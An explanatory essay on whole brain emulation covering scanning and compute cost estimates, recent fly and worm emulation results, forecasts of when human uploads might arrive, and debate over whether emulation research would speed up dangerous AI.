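If a scan divides the brain into cubes 10 nanometres wide, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ cubes. A fast electron microscope records about 200 million cubes a second, so it would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years, to scan a mouse brain. Twenty microscopes could finish in four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years.

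Expansion microscopy is slower at present. The most detailed published method took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Other light microscopes already record 56 times as fast, but not yet at a resolution fine enough to trace every neuron. Combining that speed with the detailed method would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years.

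| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Microscopes needed to finish in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | 38,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, current detailed method | 900,000 | 180,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 16,000 | 3,200 |

Faster optics would make imaging a brain far more practical, though it would still be a very large project. 16,000 microscopes could do the imaging in a year and, at $250,000 each, would cost $4 billion. But showing 20 kinds of protein might require four rounds of staining and imaging, which would roughly quadruple the work.

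At least one of the memo's appendices contains a serious mistake. It gives the width of a one-millimetre block of tissue after 16-fold expansion as 16 centimetres instead of 16 millimetres, and so overstates the volume of gel by a factor of a thousand. This does not affect the microscope count, but it is a reason to check the other estimates before accepting them.

### Learning how a brain learns

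Scanning a brain is an enormous job, but we know what finishing it would mean. It is much less clear how many rules an emulation needs, or how to discover them. The difficulty of discovering a rule depends on how long the process it describes takes.

| Process | Typical timescale | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron adds up its inputs and fires | Milliseconds | Good |
| A synapse briefly strengthens or tires | Up to a few seconds | Fairly good |
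| A synapse changes strength lastingly | Minutes to hours | Mostly from artificial laboratory conditions |
| Synapses grow and disappear | Days to weeks | Poor |

The last two processes are the kinds of plasticity that lasting memories depend on. Most existing brain models leave them out and keep every synapse at a fixed strength. Benson-Tilsen's doubts about processes slower than about five seconds concern the same gap.

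A frozen emulation of a researcher might be able to follow an argument for a short time, because ongoing brain activity can hold a few ideas. But it could not form new lasting memories, so it could not build on yesterday's failed proof or become familiar with a new idea. Henry Molaison, who lost most of both hippocampi in an operation in 1953, could hold a conversation but would forget it within minutes. He could still learn new physical skills with practice, which a frozen emulation could not.

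Language models also work with fixed connections after training, and they handle long problems by rereading their own notes. A frozen emulation could take notes too, but they would help it less, because a person can keep only a few things in mind while a language model can take in hundreds of pages at once. Someone who had to learn a new concept from scratch every few minutes would have trouble using it.

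A destructive scan shows each synapse at only one moment, so even a better scan would not reveal the rules by which neurons change. To learn those rules, researchers need to know what a neuron was like at the start, what signals it then received and how it had changed some time later.

Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, chemically fix them after different delays and examine the results. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough or has worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from those in a brain.

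Another option is to calculate the rules from the behaviour of individual molecules. A recent simulation took the equivalent of ten days on one supercomputer node to model about ten seconds of activity among roughly a thousand molecules in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse often forms. The changes that matter for learning last hundreds of times longer and involve many more molecules.

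Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small animals, in which scientists can record a brain's activity, switch particular neurons on or off and then scan the same brain. If this work shows how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and proteins, modellers could apply the method to a human brain scan without having to record every neuron in a living human brain, which nobody knows how to do. At best, researchers have recorded about 80 percent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish at once, half of those in a worm and 1 or 2 percent of those in a mouse. Even in the fish, the recordings are usually too slow to detect each time a neuron fires.

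Small errors in the rules could matter. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories by strengthening the effect of one chemical messenger at some of its receptors. An emulation with a similar error might start out resembling the researcher but learn badly or develop a different temperament. But brain chemistry varies between people and changes with age, and most people can still think well. An emulation may therefore work despite some kinds of error in the rules, but only experiments can show which.

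### Worms, fish, flies and mice

No one has yet built an emulation that reproduces most of any animal's behavior. The table shows progress so far, using the most recent figures available for each animal.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete | Nearly the whole nervous system; crawls in a virtual body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned; corrections under way in 2025 | Visual responses, in virtual and robotic bodies |
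| Fruit fly | About 167,000, including the nerve cord | Complete | Whole brain and nerve cord; finds odours and can learn to avoid one |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2 percent of the brain | 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00007 percent of the brain | Speed tests with simplified neurons |

Attempts to emulate the worm suggest that a wiring diagram alone may not be enough. Scientists published the worm's diagram in 1986, but Schons describes the behaviour of today's digital worms as limited and often inaccurate. Real worms can learn to associate a smell with an experience, while the most advanced digital worm's synapses don't change.

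The fruit fly has had the most attention. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company called this a complete brain emulation in a virtual body. In Eon's video, the fly follows a taste to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined an existing model of about 140,000 brain neurons with existing models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the brain model received signals from the virtual senses and sent a few commands to the body. The team set by hand how strongly each command affected movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The visual signals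 had so little influence on behaviour that the team called them somewhat "decorative". The system largely lacked learning, hunger and hormones.

Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington had been building a model that shows how misleading such a video can be. They connected a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes another neuroscientist who thought even a random network might do as well as Eon's. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and one of Zanichelli's co-authors, accepted that the company had not made a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call its model a digital twin or an embodied model.

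A second round of excitement followed in September, when scientists released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Enthusiasts used it to make virtual flies that seemed to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations did not simulate the full path from the senses through the brain to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly, for instance, had overtrained it on a single song, and it made little use of what it saw.

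A study from October is more convincing because it included the comparison that Eon's critics had asked for. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) modelled 172,433 cells from a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They kept the parameters of an earlier brain model unchanged and did not train the network. Fixed rules converted smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and activity in the leg neurons into steps.

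The virtual fly then searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls and reached 95 percent of them. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached only 18 percent, so the real wiring contributed something that a random network of the same size did not. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2 percent.

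Unlike the frozen models, this model could also learn. When dopamine signals could weaken certain synapses during the search, the fly began to turn away from an odour it had previously approached. This learning used a single rule for one set of synapses that biologists had already studied closely. A human researcher's brain would need many more rules, most of them still unknown.

The failures of Minnick's model also show what the wiring diagram left out. Software had predicted each neuron's chemical messenger from the images, but it was wrong about a pair of cells that normally quiet the fly's odour memory centre, so in the model they excited it. A signal to jump failed to reach the jumping muscle's neuron until the researchers added an electrical connection missing from the map. In the model, any odour activated about 68 percent of the neurons that store odour memories, compared with 5 to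 10 percent in a real fly. The researchers fixed this last problem by reducing the strength of one class of synapses to 15 percent. They knew something was wrong because other scientists had measured the same neurons in living flies, but nobody has such measurements for most of a human brain.

Progress is slower in larger brains. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists thought full fish and fly emulations could be three to eight years away. The 230,000 neurons it reported for the mouse model are a third of a percent of the mouse's brain. In the human sample, people had fully corrected 104 of about 16,000 neurons by 2025. In a new project at Stanford, scientists plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, though according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), its usefulness and feasibility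 remain in question. A model that learned only to predict such data would be a simulation in the roadmap's sense.

### What would it cost to run?

The same 2026 memo estimates that someone who had the scan and the rules would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, to run one person's emulation. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The emulation might think up to about five times as fast as the original person.

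The calculation starts from a fairly detailed model in which each neuron has five parts. A simple program would update every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second. With 170 trillion synapses, this requires about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or the full computing power of about 209,000 H100s.

Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a better program could update each synapse only when a signal arrives. In theory this cuts the work on synapses several hundredfold. But the work on neurons stays the same, and chips handle such irregular updates inefficiently, so the memo assumes an overall reduction of only 10 to 50 times. With lower-precision arithmetic, about 5,000 H100s could do the calculations, including the extra work for plasticity.

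Memory then becomes the main constraint, because the chips have to store the state of every synapse even when it is inactive, and each H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The memo's range depends mostly on how many weak synapses one can discard.

| Assumption about weak synapses | Memory needed | H100s, roughly | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 3.5 million gigabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Remove some | 2 million gigabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
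| Remove most | 1 million gigabytes | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing so many synapses, so the cheaper two rows are optimistic. Even the top row may be too low, because plasticity might need more precise numbers, according to one appendix. That would raise the memory to about 4.5 million gigabytes, which would take 56,000 H100s and cost about $112,000 an hour. Newer chips hold more, though each would cost more to rent. Zanichelli and colleagues give 288 gigabytes for one released in 2025, and about 12,000 of those could store everything in the top row.

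The speed estimate seems weaker than the cost estimate. All the chips have to finish each step before any can start the next, and at five times human speed they would have 20 millionths of a second per step. Calculating the neurons' activity would take about 11 millionths, leaving 9 for everything else, including messages between thousands of chips. At ten times human speed, there wouldn't be enough time even for the calculation. In the largest real test, which Schons describes, researchers ran a basic human-scale model on about 14,000 chips, but the connections between chips limited it to one 120th of real time. Reaching five times human speed would mean running 600 times faster than that, with more complicated neurons. Better software might make up much of the difference, but no published test has come close to five times human speed.

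If an emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run, each hour of the researcher's thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on the emulation's speed. The memo compares this with $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. An emulation would therefore have to offer something that hiring more people could not.

### Copies, repeated experiments and modification

The most obvious advantage of emulation is copying. Training an excellent researcher takes decades, and most people who are trained never become excellent. Once one excellent researcher had been emulated, making a hundred copies would require only more hardware, about two million H100s at the middle estimate. The copies would understand one another unusually well and could try a hundred approaches to the same problem. They would also start with the same blind spots, so they might be worse than a varied group at noticing a shared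 mistake.

An emulation would also make experiments on thinking much more reliable, because it would remove practice effects and differences between people. Experimenters could save an emulation's state, give it a problem, then restore the saved state and give it the same problem with one thing changed. The emulation would not remember the first attempt. Repeating each version many times would average out random variation, so experimenters could detect a small improvement without recruiting hundreds of volunteers. The result might apply only to that brain, but that would not matter if the aim were to improve that particular researcher.

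Yudkowsky's proposal to upload someone and then modify the upload relies on engineers' control over the emulated brain. Engineers could add a million connections between distant regions, or a million new neurons, without surgery, and delete them if the results were bad. They could also make one region more plastic without destabilizing memories elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen's objection that nobody knows which changes to an emulation would help remains strong, but trial and error could be a partial answer. At $40,000 an hour, a test that gave the emulation one week of thinking time would cost between $1.3 million and $6.7 million, so a thousand tests would cost billions. If the emulation is conscious, some of the failed versions might suffer, and restoring a saved state would end a version that had lived for a week.

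Trial and error would also depend heavily on modeling plasticity accurately. New connections are useful only if the rest of the brain learns to use them, which may take weeks or months. If the model's learning rules were slightly wrong, a good change could look useless, or a change could look good only because of an error in the model.

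## Could a crash programme produce uploads before AGI?

Only a few hundred people work on brain emulation, so its slow progress is weak evidence about how fast a huge, well-funded project could move. The computer scientist David Dalrymple (davidad) made the best-developed case that such a project could be fast. He had led an earlier effort to study the worm's nervous system, so he knew how hard even small brains can be. In 2023 he described what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

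### The plan and its price

Dalrymple presented the plan that May to about thirty researchers at a two-day meeting in Oxfordshire. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the organisers thought uploads could make AI safer only if AGI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and the effort brought no serious new risks. Some speakers were more optimistic than Dalrymple. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, suggested that uploading a human might be possible within five years, using a scan that would take a year and cost less than $100 million.

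In his talk, Dalrymple (2023), in *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines*, rejected electron microscopy because he wanted to see the receptors at each synapse. His plan had roughly five parts:

1. Expand preserved brain tissue and attach glowing tags to its receptors.
2. Record and disturb living neurons in organoids and in slices of human brain.
3. Train AI to work out from a scan how the neurons would behave.
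4. Automate the slicing, and send the pieces to many microscopes at once.
5. Find a way to fit the brain's dense connections onto computer hardware.

That November, Dalrymple discussed the plan in writing with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart (then at MIRI), and a host who writes as jacobjacob. Their discussion, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), started from figures of about 15 years and $500 billion.

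Dalrymple estimated the largest cost, the microscopes, during the conversation. A human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding it 11-fold in each direction would increase its volume 11³-fold, to about 1.9 cubic metres. A suitable light microscope could image 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so one microscope would need about 6 million years to image the whole volume. Finishing in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes, which at $200,000 each would cost $120 billion.

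Sandberg thought mass production would make the microscopes cheaper. If the price fell by 20 percent with each doubling of output, the last microscope would cost 1.4 percent as much as the first. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because companies have already made many such microscopes. With a thousand already in use, the price would fall only to about 13 percent of today's.

Better methods have since made a bigger difference. A method that already exists would cut Dalrymple's figure of 6 million microscope-years by 85 percent. With faster optics, the 2026 memo's estimate is 16,000 microscope-years.

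Tracing neurons has become cheaper too. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, expected a wiring diagram of the mouse brain to take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion, mostly for human corrections. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), thinks one could be made in about five years for $100 million, partly because new software from Google cuts the human work about eightyfold. Scanning a human brain would still be an enormous job, but there are now stronger reasons to doubt the plan.

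### Proteins and glia

Dalrymple worried most about the proteins in a neuron's outer membrane. People react in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for chemicals to drift far through the brain, so he concluded that quick thinking must depend on electrical signals and on chemicals crossing the tiny gaps at synapses. Membrane proteins control both. He expected that a useful scan would have to measure the amounts of at least dozens of very different kinds of these proteins, and gave about a 70 percent chance that this would be an obstacle.

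Telling many proteins apart looks hard but may be possible. Technicians might do it with more rounds of staining, if the tissue can survive them. Chemists might also join several dyes into one multicoloured tag, so that a single round of imaging could distinguish many proteins.

The project would be much cheaper if researchers could predict the proteins from a synapse's size and the neuron's shape. They could then tag only samples from each region and scan the rest with X-rays from a particle accelerator, which go deep into tissue but can't distinguish many tags. Dalrymple estimated that 300 X-ray stations would cost $3 billion and could finish in ten years if engineers first made them ten times faster. Without that improvement, the cost would be about $30 billion. Schons describes a 2021 mouse experiment in which a synapse's size predicted its strength. This is encouraging, but to build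 an emulation, researchers would also need to know how quickly each synapse responds and how it changes.

Dalrymple gave about a 30 percent chance that researchers would also have to learn something new about glia. Sandberg suspected that glia do a good deal of computation, though slowly. At the workshop, Renaud Jolivet said that glia make up 80 percent of the cells in the cortex and that computational models of them were lacking. One group there proposed a brain model that would include glia, and estimated that a first attempt would cost $3 million and the complete model would take 50 years. If emulation requires that complete model, it will not be possible by 2040.

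### Finding out what is missing

Sandberg thought the most plausible obstacle was that a simulation could fail without researchers being able to tell why. If it behaves differently from the living tissue they recorded and then scanned, the program may have a bug, the scan or the recording may be bad, or everyone may have overlooked a process that matters. Researchers can also adjust a complicated model until it fits the recording for the wrong reasons, and could spend years doing so without learning what they had missed.

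Barry Bentley told the workshop that in worms, synapses directly connect only about 1 percent of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. The other pairs might communicate in some way that a wiring diagram leaves out, or a third neuron might drive both neurons in a pair. The risk of missing such communication is a good reason to test scans on something small first.

Dalrymple suggested testing uploading methods on organoids, which can be thin enough for researchers to watch every living neuron through a microscope. Researchers could record an organoid's activity, scan it, and check whether a program built from the scan reproduces that activity. Organoids are small, so a laboratory could run many such tests. But organoids have no behaviour, which limits what the tests can show. With an uploaded worm, researchers could check whether it remembers where the original learned to find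 food. Thiergart also thought that small pieces of tissue might lack processes that occur only in a whole brain.

Sandberg proposed a test that requires no tissue. Researchers would convert an artificial network they already understand into a realistic virtual tangle of neurons and make simulated scans of it. Another team would try to recover the original network from the scans. A group at the workshop budgeted $750,000 and six months for this. The test would be a cheap way to find faults in the software, but it could not uncover a biological process that nobody had thought to include.

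### Which steps can AI speed up?

Dalrymple ranked the technical work by how soon AI could accelerate it. Tracing neurons in images came first, because AI had been doing that since 2017. Modelling the neurons' activity came next, followed by getting more information from each image and designing the microscopes. Manufacturing and repairing thousands of microscopes came last. Sandberg thought AI could also check simulations and scans for errors, but would be less able to detect that a whole process was missing.

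Schons doubts that fast AI progress will shorten the project as much as people hope, because dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve handling tissue. If laboratory work takes half the time, even instant software could only halve the total. But, as the host pointed out, faster software also lets researchers iterate more often. A team that now discovers a gap in its knowledge a few times a week might discover one several times a day. This would help most with small, quick experiments such as those on organoids.

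### The forecasts

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) models emulation as arriving once computing is affordable, scanning is good enough, and neuroscience is advanced enough to interpret a scan. Sandberg simulated 100,000 futures, drawing a random date for each of these conditions. Among the futures in which emulation arrived, half had it by 2064 and only 2.4 percent had it before 2040. With an older set of data on computing costs, half had it by 2059 and 10 percent had it before 2040.

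Computing was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of Sandberg's scenarios, but that result may be out of date. He let projects spend up to $1 billion on computing. The middle estimate for running one emulation is 20,000 H100 chips, which would cost $600 million at roughly $30,000 each. If that estimate is right, the remaining obstacles are scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg says the model's inputs are largely his own guesses.

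Schons talked to more than 50 researchers, but the dates he gives are his own estimates. His optimistic forecast is a human emulation in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, if someone first succeeds with a small animal. He budgets about $100 million for an insect emulation, excluding the cost of modelling how connections grow and disappear, which he thought too uncertain to guess. In Machine Heart's *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds?*, Isaak Freeman, who worked with Schons on the 2025 report, expects computers to be powerful enough within a decade but the whole effort to take several decades.

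| Forecast | Date | What would exist | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIntyre (2023) | By 2028 | A human upload | AI can learn to interpret brain structure |
| Dalrymple (2023) | Before 2040 | A human upload, probably unable to form memories | Unlimited funding |
| Schons (2026) | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A generic human brain, not a particular person | Success with a small animal, then generous funding |
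| Sandberg (2014) | Median 2064, with half of the dates between 2053 and 2080 | One human emulation at normal speed | Emulation is possible |
| 2026 memo | About a year or more after superintelligent AI | A particular person who can learn | The AI does the research |

McIntyre's date already looks wrong, because the US National Institutes of Health aims to have scanned only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Dalrymple's date is harder to judge, because nobody has started the programme he described. If it began now and took 15 years, it would finish in about 2041. Eon Systems' virtual fly gives little reason to expect anything sooner, since it largely lacked learning.

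*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that researchers tend to expect other forms of AGI to arrive first. A crash programme might bring the later dates for emulation forward by a decade or more, but nobody has shown that the neuroscience could be solved that quickly with more money.

### A running brain or a working researcher?

The human-scale model that ran at a 120th of normal speed resembled a real brain only loosely. A team at Fudan University in China built it and ran it for about five minutes of brain time in 2024. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member, and gave each neuron far fewer connections than a real one has. Even if the model could think, it would need almost ten years to do a month's thinking.

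Dalrymple's plan would also produce something well short of a working researcher. Benson-Tilsen objected that the argument from fast reactions leaves out the slower changes that hard thinking may depend on. Dalrymple answered that uploads from any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories.

The host wondered how much this would matter, and guessed that an upload of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, made just before the exam, would do about as well as the person. A commenter replied that the medallist had done most of the hard learning in the months before, and that a frozen copy of a great physicist would know a lot of string theory but could not build new knowledge on top of new knowledge. The pessimists need someone who can keep building knowledge in this way, as the physicist can.

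Frozen uploads could still be useful if alignment can be divided into pieces so small that nobody has to remember the last one. Dalrymple was very unsure whether this idea, called factored cognition, is true. He also said that he did not expect even uploads with full plasticity to save the world, which was partly why he wasn't pursuing the plan himself. Yudkowsky agreed that faster researchers would not be enough. He guessed that after a hundred years of work, ordinary alignment researchers would choose something that seemed like a solution but wasn't, and kill everyone. He still saw promise in uploading because he expected people to be able to upgrade the uploads.

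### Would superintelligent AI still need a year?

The 2026 memo considers how quickly emulation could follow if superintelligent AI did the research. Writing software and planning experiments would take almost no time, so the remaining delays would come from biology.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change | 3 months | 12 months | Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature |
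| Test on mice | 2 months | 4 months | Scanning a brain, comparing behaviour and correcting mistakes |
| Scan a human brain | 2 months | 4 months | Preparing and imaging the tissue |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months | |

The author estimates that a crash programme would take about six months at the very best, and realistically more than a year. The stages mostly have to happen in order, because a mouse emulation depends on knowing the rules of plasticity, and it would be reckless to destroy a person's brain before the method had worked on a mouse.

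Some of this time looks avoidable. Laboratories could keep mature neurons in stock, so that an experiment could begin on the day the AI designed it. They could also scan preserved human brains early and interpret the scans later, though they might find they had used the wrong tags. Simulating molecules could replace many experiments, but each simulated measurement would currently cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one.

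A superintelligent AI might also invent a better scanner. Sandberg imagined a chip that takes tissue apart while its sensors identify every molecule, but nobody can build one today. The memo's author doubts that any method could avoid the basic problem of getting so much information out of such a small space. That doubt is reasonable, but any prediction about what a superintelligence cannot invent is very uncertain.

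Other parts of the schedule look too short. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes with the faster optics. The world makes a few hundred suitable ones a year, so the AI would have to set up factories for them during the earlier stages. It would also take ten weeks to test whether a finished upload running at five times human speed stays sane and useful for a subjective year.

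A year is therefore a fair guess, though only the several weeks of tissue chemistry seem hard to avoid with present methods. But even a few weeks would be too long for an upload to help align the first superintelligent AI, because in this scenario people have already trusted that AI to design the upload.

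## Would research on brain emulation make AI more dangerous?

Researchers on an emulation project would spend years learning how brains work before they produced an upload, and AI developers could use what they learned. Benson-Tilsen would be glad to have an upload, but he thinks that trying to make one does more harm than good by default. This objection is separate from those about speed and feasibility, because a project could do harm even if it never finished.

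### Benson-Tilsen's argument

In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), Benson-Tilsen accepts that a true emulation could improve its own intelligence and might then stop AGI from killing everyone. His argument against trying to build one goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers can't emulate a whole brain without first making partial emulations, which are working models of some part or principle of the brain.
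2. A partial emulation that captures something important about human intelligence would help people who are building AGI, and they would get hold of it.
3. Emulating a whole person is so hard that a project will probably stall along the way or take many years.
4. Faster progress towards AGI makes human extinction more likely.
5. So a project that makes serious progress does harm until it is almost finished, and most projects will never get that far.

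He says that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problems would be quite bad. The percentages are only illustrative.

A partial emulation need not resemble a person at all. One of his examples is a simulation of a single neuron that stays accurate over a long time, which would have to include the rules for how the neuron changes. He also counts the tools for making such models. He worries less about ordinary neuroscience because he thinks it is fairly unlikely to produce partial emulations soon.

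Some parts of the brain will be much easier to model than others. The cortex consists largely of similar circuits repeated many times, so a good model of one piece may apply to much of the rest, but rare cell types deep in the brain need separate study. A project could therefore usefully model how people learn long before it could model what makes them kind.

Researchers might use machine learning to get past the hard parts of brain emulation. If they can't work out how synapses change during sleep, for example, they could train a program to change the emulation's synapses in whatever way scores best on memory tests. The emulation might then remember as well as a person does, but many different learning rules could produce those scores, and most would differ from the human one. Benson-Tilsen imagines an emulation that is just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly becomes more alien.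 The reason to trust an upload is that it is a copy of a person, and each trained substitute makes it less of one. The researchers would also have shown AI developers how to combine pieces of a brain with trained parts to get a more capable system.

A secret project could in theory withhold its partial results until it had emulated a whole person. He doubts that anyone could keep such a large project secret for so many years. Staff leave and take their knowledge with them, and outsiders who learn only that something is possible have a reason to try it. He also considers a project that copies the brain without trying to understand it. In practice it would still have to test its methods on small pieces, and a machine that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex.

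The second premise has the least evidence. Benson-Tilsen's impression is that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, which he attributes to neuroscience's limited progress. One well-known exception is the convolutional network, long the standard design for recognising images. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's findings about the visual cortex of cats. So partial knowledge of a brain can matter to AI, although Fukushima needed only a rough principle, not an emulation.

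Benson-Tilsen points to Flourish, a company with $500 million. A neuroscientist who works there says it wants data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". Astera Neuro has a similar plan. Benson-Tilsen expects such groups to adopt any cheaper or more accurate method that an emulation project invents. But he concedes that if one of them finds the algorithm first, an emulation project would have little left to leak, and racing to finish it might make sense.

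He says that these opinions are mostly recent, that he is far from an expert in neuroscience, and that he hasn't tried hard to find an emulation plan that avoids the problem.

### The earlier debate

People who wanted uploads had seen this danger long before. In an early talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon presented joint work with Carl Shulman on whether uploads should come first. If a country led an arms race by four years, as she said the United States did with the atomic bomb, uploads that think a thousand times faster than people would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to work on safety. At the fivefold speed described as possible in the 2026 memo on emulation, they would have 20 years.

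Salamon did not think the world could stop at uploads, because uploads could design AGI faster than people can. She was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three also speed up brain-like AI.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was most afraid of neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying a particular person. It would be messier than an AI designed from scratch, and so harder to give chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that a copied person might have. He also argued that uploads would not remove the later danger from designed AI, which will probably be more powerful. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* makes this point too, and warns that two dangerous transitions could be riskier than one.

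Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed that neuromorphic AI was the worst of the three. He drew expected safety as a J-shaped curve, which falls as an AI becomes more like a brain and then climbs steeply as it approaches a complete copy. He still preferred uploads to come before designed AI, because uploads could think faster than biological people and might handle the later transition to designed AI better.

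A made-up example shows how both views can be reasonable. Suppose designed AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it comes first. Suppose also that uploads have a 10 percent chance of causing one when they arrive, and then reduce the risk from designed AI to 30 percent. The total risk with uploads first is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37 percent, so going through both transitions is safer than going straight to designed AI.

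Suppose that neuromorphic AI would be 70 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, and that a push for emulation has a probability *p* of producing neuromorphic AI before emulation. The total risk becomes 0.7*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*), which exceeds 50 percent when *p* is above about 39 percent. Eth supported speeding up emulation only if this could be done without making neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. Benson-Tilsen in effect thinks *p* is high for almost any serious project.

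Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also concluded that the risk depends on the order of the research. They thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that emulations of more people would exist at the start. They thought open research would be safer if the computers can be kept secure, and tentatively recommended open science and free software. Benson-Tilsen's argument implies nearly the opposite, since AI developers could most easily adopt openly published methods.

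### The case for mapping the brain anyway

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI might come to work like a brain, agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim for a complete emulation but disagrees about connectomics, which maps the connections between neurons. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he divides the brain into two parts. The cortex and a few other regions mainly learn. The hypothalamus and brainstem, small, old regions beneath the cortex, do other things, including determining what should feel rewarding.

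Like the weights of a trained AI, an adult's cortical wiring stores what has been learned but contains little information about how the learning happened. Byrnes expects a full map to add little that would help anyone build AGI, partly for this reason and partly because neuroscientists have already published an enormous number of papers on the structure of the cortex.

The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits that researchers mostly ignore unless they matter for a disease. In a comment on Benson-Tilsen's essay, Byrnes estimates that there are a few thousand groups of neurons to study and that scientists carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate the work would take centuries. A wiring map would show which groups to study first, which might help explain where compassion comes from. Byrnes wants this work done before anyone works out the cortex, because otherwise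 people will have an algorithm capable of AGI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. Existing maps of a cubic millimetre of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Meanwhile, AI companies train their models partly on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which shape what a model does without clearly changing its internal drives.

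This is a reasonable hope, but nobody has yet used a wiring map to design a drive for an AI. Byrnes says a map would still need a lot of interpretation and probably further experiments. A project that maps a whole brain would also map the cortex.

At a 2019 workshop, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that even full emulation research wouldn't necessarily help AI much, according to Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019). Wiley suggests this is because researchers need to reproduce what neurons do at a low level, but don't need to understand the resulting algorithm. This argument is more convincing for a frozen emulation than for one that can learn, because researchers building one that learns would have to discover how neurons change.

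A newer argument is that AI is already too far ahead for brain research to speed it up much. One critic of Benson-Tilsen's essay wrote that AI companies have no trouble improving their systems without help from brain research. The critic added that researchers can already read every activation inside a language model and still have no theory of its intelligence, so scanning neurons may not provide one either. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day on average. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring it forward by about three months, though a single important discovery could make that estimate far too low.

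Benson-Tilsen replied to his critic that if uploads are to rescue people from AI, they must be able to do something important that AI systems can't. A successful project would therefore put that ability into a computer, where others could copy it and train it further. This is a good answer to anyone who wants uploads for their intelligence, but a weaker one to someone who wants them for their values, since an upload no cleverer than existing AI could still be worth having if people could trust it more.

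### Could people trust an emulation?

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* raises the hope that an upload of a human would come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model would. That depends on how accurate the copy is and which parts of it are wrong.

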